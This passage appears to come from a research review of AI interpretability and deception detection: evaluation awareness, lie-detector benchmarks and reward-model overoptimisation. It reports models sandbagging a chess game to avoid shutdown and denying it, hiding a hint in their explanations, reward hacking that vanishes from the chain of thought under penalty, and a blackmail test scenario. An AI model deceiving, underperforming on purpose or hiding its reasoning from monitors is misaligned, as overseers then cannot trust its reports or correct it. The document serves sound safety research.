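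The added numbers might have made the model more likely to mention mice whether or not it had planned a rhyme. Another experiment partly addresses this objection. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave one even though the user asked for an odd number. The researchers replaced words for reward with words for penalty in the description of the model's activation. When they steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the description captured something that influenced the choice, though the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the activation might represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain answers rather than a belief about rewards, since any of these could respond to the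 steering in the same way.

The most practical success was explaining why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

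This discovery supports their account of the cause, but it can't show how often such leads are right without a count of the leads that failed. It also doesn't show that they needed the NLA. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training data predated the NLA paper, and asked each for five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 named the right cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten.

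Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether these tools help explain thousands of behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Each such experiment provides a known answer about what caused the behaviour. The researchers showed another agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour.

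None of the activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders improved the agent's predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. Among edits that did change the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier because they put something in the activations that is absent from the prompt, such as a secret word. A natural behaviour may depend on an ordinary part of the prompt, which the agent can already see.

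This test is also a proxy, as the researchers acknowledge, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. They argue that failing it is still a bad sign for harder questions where no such experiment is possible. They did not allow steering or other interventions because these would have come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore applies only to reading activations with an NLA, not to its other uses.

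### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Developers usually check for this recognition by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, yet unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% of cases for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

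Asking a model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested doesn't settle what it believed at the time, because the question may lead it to notice clues it had missed, and it may not answer honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used their NLA to translate the model's internal state into text. In one test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to replace it. The model declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA description contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

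Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for that reading, because nobody can observe what the model believes. They instead used *validation by predicted variation*. They created conditions that should make the belief stronger or weaker, then checked whether the readings changed in the same direction. Someone without a reference temperature could check a thermometer in a similar way, by moving it from shade into sunlight. A rise would show that the thermometer responds to something about the sunlight, but not that its degrees are correct.

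To get a reading for a transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if a grader found awareness in any of the descriptions. They then varied the conditions in three ways:

- **Tests and real use.** Readings were above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, the NLA flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.
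- **Steering.** The researchers added or subtracted a direction computed from a prompt that told the model it was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the readings rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it.
- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite test questions to look like ordinary requests, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone in a laboratory. Readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

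The results show that the readings track something related to whether the model is in a test. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be the artificiality of a prompt or the format of a benchmark, either of which would vary with a belief about being tested. Steering doesn't rule this out, because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, and the verbaliser may have detected the added numbers directly. An exam format may also lead a model to believe it is in a test, but a model can represent the format without drawing that conclusion.

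The results also don't show that any particular reading is correct, or that the percentages are accurate. Suppose one description in 100 mentions a test. If the samples are independent, checking 50 tokens would flag about 39% of transcripts, while checking 10 would flag about 10%, even though the model is the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their rule is arbitrary and recommend using the readings only to compare conditions. On the blackmail evaluation, the readings were lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion also did not mention it.

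Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth with a model organism. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to keep using the symbol without mentioning tests in its reasoning. When they told the model it was not being evaluated, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset in that comparison. Telling the model it was being evaluated made the symbol more common on most of those datasets.

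They then tested whether other tools could predict the symbol from activations before it appeared. The tools were built for the original Qwen model, so they contained no information about what the symbol meant. The median AUROC across four datasets was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best version of the Jacobian lens, and 0.63 for the best activation oracle setting. These figures may be too high, because the researchers used the same datasets to pick the best of many versions. On one of the datasets, none of the three tools clearly beat chance. The researchers did not test NLAs.

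The symbol is an imperfect label for awareness. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to one set of multiple-choice exam questions but only 5% of answers to a set of harmful requests written as a safety test. The original Qwen model had expressed suspicion about the purpose of 14% of those requests. A tool that correctly detected such suspicion could therefore be marked wrong whenever the symbol was absent.

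## Lie detectors for language models

Labels for lying, like labels for test awareness, depend on what a model believes, which nobody can look up. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is wrong, but it may be mistaken rather than lying. Many definitions of lying also require an intention to mislead, and by those definitions a model writing dialogue for a villain isn't lying.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, try to measure the belief separately. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Consistent answers count as the model's belief, $B$. A pressure prompt then gives the model a reason to say something else, for example by asking it to draft a press statement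 for someone the truth would embarrass. A second language model extracts the claim, $S$, from the response. They label the response a lie if $S \ne B$, but not if the model dodges the question or has no consistent belief.

Comparing $B$ with the truth gives a separate score for accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of +0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). A test of factual accuracy therefore can't replace a test of honesty.

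Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. This check measures how well the second model reads responses. It doesn't show that a neutral answer reveals a belief, or that the tested model intended to mislead anyone, since Ren and colleagues rely on the prompts to supply the intention. One of the benchmark's six prompt types has no belief questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these prompts state the relevant facts, so labelling the responses means assuming that the model believes those facts.

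### False statements that may not be lies

Smith and colleagues argue that labels like these can be wrong in three ways. One is that a false statement may be a reflex, much as a stick insect makes predators believe it is a twig without planning to deceive them. Models sometimes deny having abilities that they plainly show in other contexts, perhaps because training taught them to respond that way to certain topics. These denials may not be lies, just as a model may not be lying if it says the sky is green because it was trained to.

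The model may also be playing a role. In one MASK prompt, the model is a guard at a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents are safe after a security incident. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed it was addressing a President. When they asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, all except Gemma found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. This doesn't prove that the models were suspicious when they answered the President, because the question may have made them suspicious.

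A commenter on the paper's forum post questioned whether the distinction between deceiving and playing a deceiver always makes sense for a language model, which first learned to imitate all sorts of writers. Human actors have a self to return to, and they drop the part if someone gets hurt. The commenter argued that the important question for safety is whether a model would also drop the part when the stakes became real, which is hard to test without creating real stakes.

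Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini abandon that identity. With MASK prompts, by contrast, a single line telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always worked. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so Smith and colleagues doubt that it was just following instructions and think it had come to believe the claim. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but sincere, and comparing it with what Gemini says about itself elsewhere would wrongly label it a lie.

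### Ways round the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five ways to avoid these difficulties. They think each is useful but none is enough alone.

**Looking for known falsehoods.** Researchers could ignore the model's intentions and detect any statement it believes to be false. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them would also catch the lies that matter. But researchers still need to know what the model believes, whether a prompt has changed those beliefs, and how to classify fiction.

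A researcher who also works on lie detection replied under the forum post that this approach is the most promising. The researcher argued that we can clearly measure whether a model believes many factual statements, and that people should be able to detect when a model says something it believes to be false. The researcher agreed that the work is slow, and reported making a labelling mistake of this kind and correcting it after criticism from the Google team.

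The reply is convincing for statements like the one about the poverty rate, because researchers can find a setting where the model has no reason to lie about it. If a model hides a goal from everyone, there may be no such setting. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning a model is least reliable when the model is keeping up a lie. Researchers then have to infer its belief from its behavior elsewhere, which requires another bridging assumption.

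**Reading the model's reasoning.** Many models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. If a model writes that it will deceive the user and then does, researchers can label the answer deceptive with little doubt. But if they take all their labels from written reasoning, they will label every unmentioned deception as honest. They can't tell whether a detector picks up deception or only *talk* about deception, because every answer they labeled deceptive comes with such talk.

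An accident at Google shows how training can make written reasoning less reliable as a source of labels. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for *reward hacking* (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

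If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled. Counting only admissions would have suggested that the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

If researchers had used the model's reasoning to label shortcuts for a detector test, the labels would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. A detector that correctly flagged shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention would have been marked as raising false alarms. Google could count these unmentioned shortcuts because they leave signs in the solution, but a false denial of a hidden goal may leave no such sign.

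Researchers could instead train a known belief into a model and then train the model to deny it. But training doesn't always instil the belief, and researchers have to check whether it did in the same ways they would check any other belief. They can't find out just by asking the model if they have also trained it to hide the belief.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore trained 13 new ones from two Qwen models and looked for the beliefs in their reasoning. One had learned that the user is female. When the user asked it to translate a sentence into French, it reasoned that it should use feminine word endings, and did. When the user asked it directly about their gender, it reasoned that it knew the answer but should deny knowing it,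 then said it had no information.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, measuring *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. Three of the detectors use the model's activations or the probabilities it gives to possible answers. On the original Qwen models, which lied because a prompt gave them a reason to, these three had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, they scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65. The fourth detector, a language model that read the trained models' reasoning, scored 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the beliefs were there.

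This advantage comes from a circularity that Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies they can already detect in some setting. Cooney and colleagues also found that, across 31 models, all four detectors did better on prompted lies from more capable models. That trend is encouraging, but it comes from a kind of lie that the detectors could already catch.

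**Studying natural behaviour.** A model that uses software tools can reveal a belief through its actions, for example by altering a test and then claiming to have passed it. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such cases, but warn that they can be even harder to label because the model's actions have more possible explanations. Current models may also never deceive strategically in natural settings.

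Nobody can yet test whether lie detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones, but researchers can run a weaker test by training a detector on some kinds of simple lie and trying it on other kinds.

### Training on half the lie types

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues ran this test in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026). They suspected that earlier detectors had failed because they had often learned from lies that the models hadn't written themselves. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings where models produced their own lies.

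One setting tested *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The researchers told a model in its prompt that it would be permanently shut down if its chess rating rose above 1,200. The model chose a poor move and, when asked, said it was the best available. In another setting, the researchers gave a model example questions in which a star marked the correct answer, then a question with the star beside a wrong answer. The model chose the starred answer and gave a plausible explanation that never mentioned the star. Other settings tested *sycophancy*, where a model abandons its stated belief to agree with the user, and some used prompts from MASK.

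The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained each detector on half the lie types and tested it on both halves, with equal numbers of lies and honest answers. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75. That was barely better than Gemma without fine-tuning, and more training didn't close the gap between the two halves.

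Detectors transferred best between similar settings. One trained on models falsely denying that they could read ASCII art did well on the chess games, where the model also feigned inability. Detectors trained on other types of lies almost never caught sandbagging. The detectors therefore still failed to generalise, even though Hopkins and colleagues had removed one suspected cause, lies that the model hadn't written.

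The labels may explain some of this. Originally, a response was labelled a lie if the model changed its answer under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with access to the correct answers and other details of each case, and changed about 25% of them. Many of these changes were in sycophancy cases, where a hint about the user's opinion can make a model's answer change at random, and every random change towards the user's view had originally been labelled a lie. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5 on 80% of one set of factual lies and 70% of the unexplained stars, but each figure comes from only about ten examples. Eight agreements in ten are compatible with a true agreement rate from about 45% to 97%.

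Any remaining label errors that matter are probably systematic. Random errors in a quarter of the labels in each class would limit even a perfect detector to an AUROC of 0.75, close to the result on new lie types. But they would also have limited the score on familiar types, where the detectors reached 0.95. If the labels instead count every role-played falsehood as a lie, for instance, a detector can score well by recognising role-play, then lose that advantage on other lie types.

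Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations, which have different consequences for anyone building a detector:

- **The model can't observe its own decision.** The process that writes the explanation may have no information about the star. The model would then be inventing a reason, with nothing to conceal, and training it to report the lie could not work. In line with this, models did better when asked whether *another* AI had lied in the conversation than when asked about themselves.
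- **The behaviour is a reflex.** An unsure model may agree with the user because of how the question is framed. In one sycophancy setting, GPT-5's review changed 46% of the labels.
- **The context changed the model's belief.** A model playing a company spokesperson may believe the company's account of a product recall while in that role. The label would then be wrong, and the detector would be learning to spot a change of context.

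They did not examine the models' internals to decide between these. The study also covers only one method, which trains a model to answer a question about a conversation, so it doesn't rule out a general sign of lying in the activations.

Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without any training when researchers asked it about the lies. However, GPT-5 had assigned the labels under instructions to judge whether a response conflicted with the evidence and *not* to infer intent. A capable model asked a similar question about the same conversation is likely to agree with those labels. Some of the data also included a prompt that openly told the model to lie, a case Hopkins and colleagues call trivial for a monitor that can read the prompt. The score shows that large models recognise contradictions visible in a conversation, but a model can lie about a hidden goal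 without contradicting anything in the conversation.

### What probes learn from lies

Probes have similar trouble with unfamiliar lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so the prompt could not reveal which answer was true. The probes often tracked how likely a response was, or whether the model was following an instruction, because both had coincided with truth in the probes' training data. Those that tracked instruction-following are real examples of the instruction detector described at the start of the discussion.

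*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Probes for Llama 3.3 70B trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four, although they failed to detect sycophantic lies. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every dataset, so a single direction in the activations separates truth from falsehood across all of them.

Hopkins and colleagues found that training on more types of lie did not help with types they had left out. This is compatible with the probe result, which suggests that $\lambda$ in the error bound for a new setting is small for these datasets, meaning that one classifier can succeed in all of them. But finding that classifier required labelled examples from every domain. Someone with labels for only some kinds of lie might train a probe that uses a different direction, and could not tell from its score that it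 did.

### Judges that already know the answer

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of prompted and trained lies, in 2025. According to Cooney and colleagues, two established kinds of detector had balanced accuracy near chance in many of its settings. Some of its labels are also open to question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* explains that in one setting, a reply counts as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. In another, the user says that a correct answer will help them build a biological weapon and asks for a single letter. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so on purpose, so it may not have been trying to deceive the user.

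The research group EleutherAI raises the same objection to the benchmark's definition of lying, which doesn't mention intent. In its example, a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, says that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as deception, though it wouldn't mislead any reader.

EleutherAI was one of 19 teams in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition that ran in July 2026 and used the same definition. *Black-box* detectors could use the conversation, the suspect model's answers to further questions, and a small trusted model as a judge. *White-box* detectors could also use the suspect model's internals. The organisers provided two validation sets, Iris and Notus, with lies from three model families. The table gives the average AUROC across the families.

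| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge, black-box | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' averaged probe, white-box | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI's black-box method | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's white-box method | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The organisers' judge scored almost perfectly on Iris but did little better than chance on Notus. A developer who had only Iris would have thought the judge was ready to use. EleutherAI's scores on Notus are much better, but two researchers and their coding agents had tried about 290 detector modules over the month, and teams could have an entry scored every half hour. The researchers noticed that entries with nearly equal scores could behave very differently on unfamiliar deception, so they built a more varied collection of 28 datasets to test their methods.

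The black-box method works largely by checking facts. The judge first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a list of plain claims and uses its own knowledge to decide whether the reply is honest or deceptive. The white-box method adds the suspect's own verdict on the conversation, and uses a probe only when the conversation involves software tools and contains no claims the judge can check.

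EleutherAI tested how well a judge could detect lies from knowledge alone. The researchers found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five, and 60 that it got wrong every time. They paired every question with the same reply, in which Gemma apologised and said it didn't know. This reply was false for the first 60 questions and true for the others. Three judges still distinguished the two groups with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether a small Qwen model could answer each question did better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

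The judges apparently succeeded because models learn from much the same text, so a judge can use its own knowledge to estimate what another model knows. This helps expose a model that falsely denies common knowledge. It doesn't help determine whether a model has a secret goal, because the judge has no such goal of its own to refer to. It also becomes less useful when the model being tested knows far more than the judge, which is likely when people most need the detector.

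Probes that read the tested model's internals could avoid this dependence, but EleutherAI's probes were less reliable than its judge. Each of the five probes that the researchers tested across their larger collection gave significantly *higher* deception scores to honest answers than to lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. A probe reversed in this way is worse than one known to guess at random, because it would direct suspicion towards honest answers. Without labels, its scores would look the same as a working probe's.

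### Tests that researchers would find more convincing

In February 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI asked about 25 researchers how the field should test lie detectors. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that they proposed around 30 designs and voted on them. They gave low ratings to sycophancy datasets and transcripts of models lying on instruction because they considered them too easy or too unlike realistic deception. Many existing labels come from these sources.

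The participants' favourite design was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another team, which can question the model, tries to catch it with a monitor. Another popular idea was to ask a model about its motives after it does something suspicious, and apply the detector to those answers rather than the original behaviour. They also liked bluffing games such as Liar's Poker, where the rules establish who is deceiving whom, and debates that measure whether a detector helps a judge reach better conclusions.

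Bluffing games have clear labels, but every player expects bluffs, so the models may be playing a role in the sense that worries Smith and colleagues. The secret-task contest partly avoids the problem of establishing what a model believes, because the teams can score whether the monitor caught the task. How much the contest proves depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a *weak hope*, that detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a *strong hope*, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector that responds to general misbehaviour may be good enough for the weak hope, and a contest can show that it catches planted misbehaviour. To support the strong hope, the first team would also have to prove what its model believed while it was lying.

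Nearly all the participants wanted every paper on deception detection to explain how its authors know that a model is lying. Most also wanted evidence about how the method transfers to new kinds of data. The participants were less keen to require tests of what happens when developers train a model against a detector, which several groups called a major research question of its own. Such training may teach the model to evade the detector instead of to be honest.

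## Reward models scored on labelled comparisons

Researchers usually test a lie detector on models that nobody has trained to fool it. But developers train a policy to produce whatever a reward model scores highly, including any outputs that the reward model overrates.

In the simplest test on labelled comparisons, the reward model $r$ gets a comparison right if it gives the preferred response $y^+$ a higher score than the other response $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$. Its *accuracy* is the share of $N$ comparisons that it gets right:

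$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. Guessing scores 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting one correct response against three wrong ones. The reward model has to score the correct response above all three, so guessing gets 25%. A model that wins 90% of single comparisons would pass only about 73% of these items if the comparisons were independent. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and the responses are labelled in different ways. For instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", a program checks whether a response complies. For factual questions, two language models have to agree on which responses are accurate. The researchers checked every maths item by hand.

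### Selecting responses and training a policy

Developers use reward models in two main ways. In *best-of-n* selection, they generate $n$ responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In policy training, they update the weights, and the policy can eventually produce responses that the original model would almost never have written.

Researchers measure how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from the original policy $\pi_0$ by the *KL divergence*, which averages over the new policy's responses:

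$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the original model is zero if the two are identical, and about 2.3 if every response the new policy writes is ten times as likely as before. For best-of-n, the standard formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing from 16 responses gives a KL of 1.8, and choosing from 1,000 gives only 5.9, because best-of-n can only select from responses the original model produces.

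### A gold model in place of human judgment

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good when people make it a target. Researchers had often seen this with reward models, whose scores kept rising while the responses got worse. To measure the effect precisely, people would have had to judge responses at every stage of many training runs, which was too expensive.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the *gold* model, as a stand-in for the true quality of responses. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model, trained smaller *proxy* reward models on most of them, and optimised against the proxies. They could look up the gold score at each stage of the optimisation.

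The gold score rose at first and later fell, which they call *overoptimisation*. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, two formulas describe the gain in gold score over the original policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger $\alpha$ means more improvement from the same amount of optimisation, and a larger $\beta$ means that overoptimisation sets in sooner. To see the shape of the best-of-n curve, take the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

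| Responses to choose from | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$. Choosing from 60,000 responses loses a third of that peak gain, even though the selected responses have higher proxy scores than those at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it reaches 1.36 at $d = 2.7$ and falls back to zero at $d = 7.4$. A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell when the policy passes the peak.

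Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses before testing it on up to 60,000, and its predictions held. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same KL.

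Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response whose proxy score is two points above average then has an expected gold score one point above average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but more optimisation still raises the expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing responses outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. In terms of the error bound for a new setting, optimisation makes the target diverge from the source in a direction where the proxy is wrong.

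Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh labels as the policy changes. If the constants stay the same and the policy covers the distance in $k$ equal rounds, the reinforcement learning formula implies an extra gain of

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 4$, each doubling of the number of rounds adds 1.4 points, so two rounds add 1.4 and four add 2.8. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not run the experiment.

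The gold model also simplifies the problem. It replaces human labels, which can themselves differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold score based on the same judgments would have counted that as success. The gold and proxy models were built alike, so they may share errors that the experiment can't reveal. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that their formulas may not hold for policies that can.

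### Later work on overoptimisation

The reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score and found the same rise and fall. A quadratic formula in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports the general shape more strongly than the exact equation. Correcting for response length did not prevent overoptimisation.

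Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a policy learns about them only through $M$ comparisons. If $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then no policy within a KL budget $K$ can gain more than

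$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

One part of the proof limits how much a policy can gain by moving a distance $K$. The other limits how good the best response in the comparisons can be, since the data contains no information about other responses. The smaller limit applies, so once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, moving the policy further can't raise the limit and risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

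Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, so more labels help, but ever more slowly. $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises from 2.63 at 1,000 comparisons to 3.03 at 10,000, and only to 3.39 at 100,000. For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ fitted just as well. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so they did not test real policy training, and nobody has tested the rule with human preferences.

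Many developers now use *generative* reward models, language models that judge responses in words. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that judges giving only a verdict usually produced better policies, as measured by a gold evaluator, than judges that reasoned first. The study used creative writing, where a judge's accuracy on fixed comparisons can stop improving while its scores continue to diverge from the gold evaluator's.

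### What a benchmark score predicts

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 predicts how useful a reward model will be. To measure usefulness in best-of-n sampling, they generated 16 responses to each question in a set of standard tests, had each of 113 reward models pick one, and scored the picks. These scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores.

They also used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tülu 3 8B, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. In the table, a reward model counts as matched if it came from the Tülu family, as the policy did, and learned from preference data that included the kind of prompts used in PPO. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

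| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight matched models | 55.5–68.5 | 51.2–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| A ninth matched model | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Three poor matched models | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two Tülu models trained on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

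Beyond a modest level, a higher benchmark score brought no visible benefit. The eight matched models' benchmark scores spanned 13 points, but the policies trained on them with PPO spanned only 1.2 points, and the model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The benchmark did identify very poor reward models, which Malik and colleagues had trained on reversed preferences. One of these reduced the policy's average to 38.0.

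The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at selecting responses, but training with them barely improved the policy. Selection requires a reward model to rank 16 responses from a fixed model, which is close to what the benchmark measures. In policy training, it has to guide a model whose responses keep changing. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own family of models, but they did not establish why a mismatch between the reward model's family and the policy's makes training so much less effective. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training method to one's own policy, instead of using that reward model itself.

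The correlation of 0.87 should also be interpreted cautiously, because the 113 reward models varied widely in quality. Among the eight matched models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is only about 0.35. A benchmark that distinguishes good reward models from bad ones may not help a developer choose between two good ones.

The narrow range after PPO may partly reflect how Malik and colleagues reported it. For each reward model, they tried several training settings and reported the best intermediate version of the policy. If a policy improved and then got worse, the reported figure would show only the improvement. They could identify the best version because they scored the policies on tests with known answers. A developer training a policy on questions nobody can answer would have to decide when to stop without such scores.

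### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy on labelled comparisons depends only on which response in each pair it scores higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that policy training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give a bad, a middling or a good response. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, while another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank every pair correctly, so both have 100% accuracy and would always pick the same response in best-of-n selection.

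In a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each response $y$, training changes that number at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\left(r(y) - \bar r\right)$$

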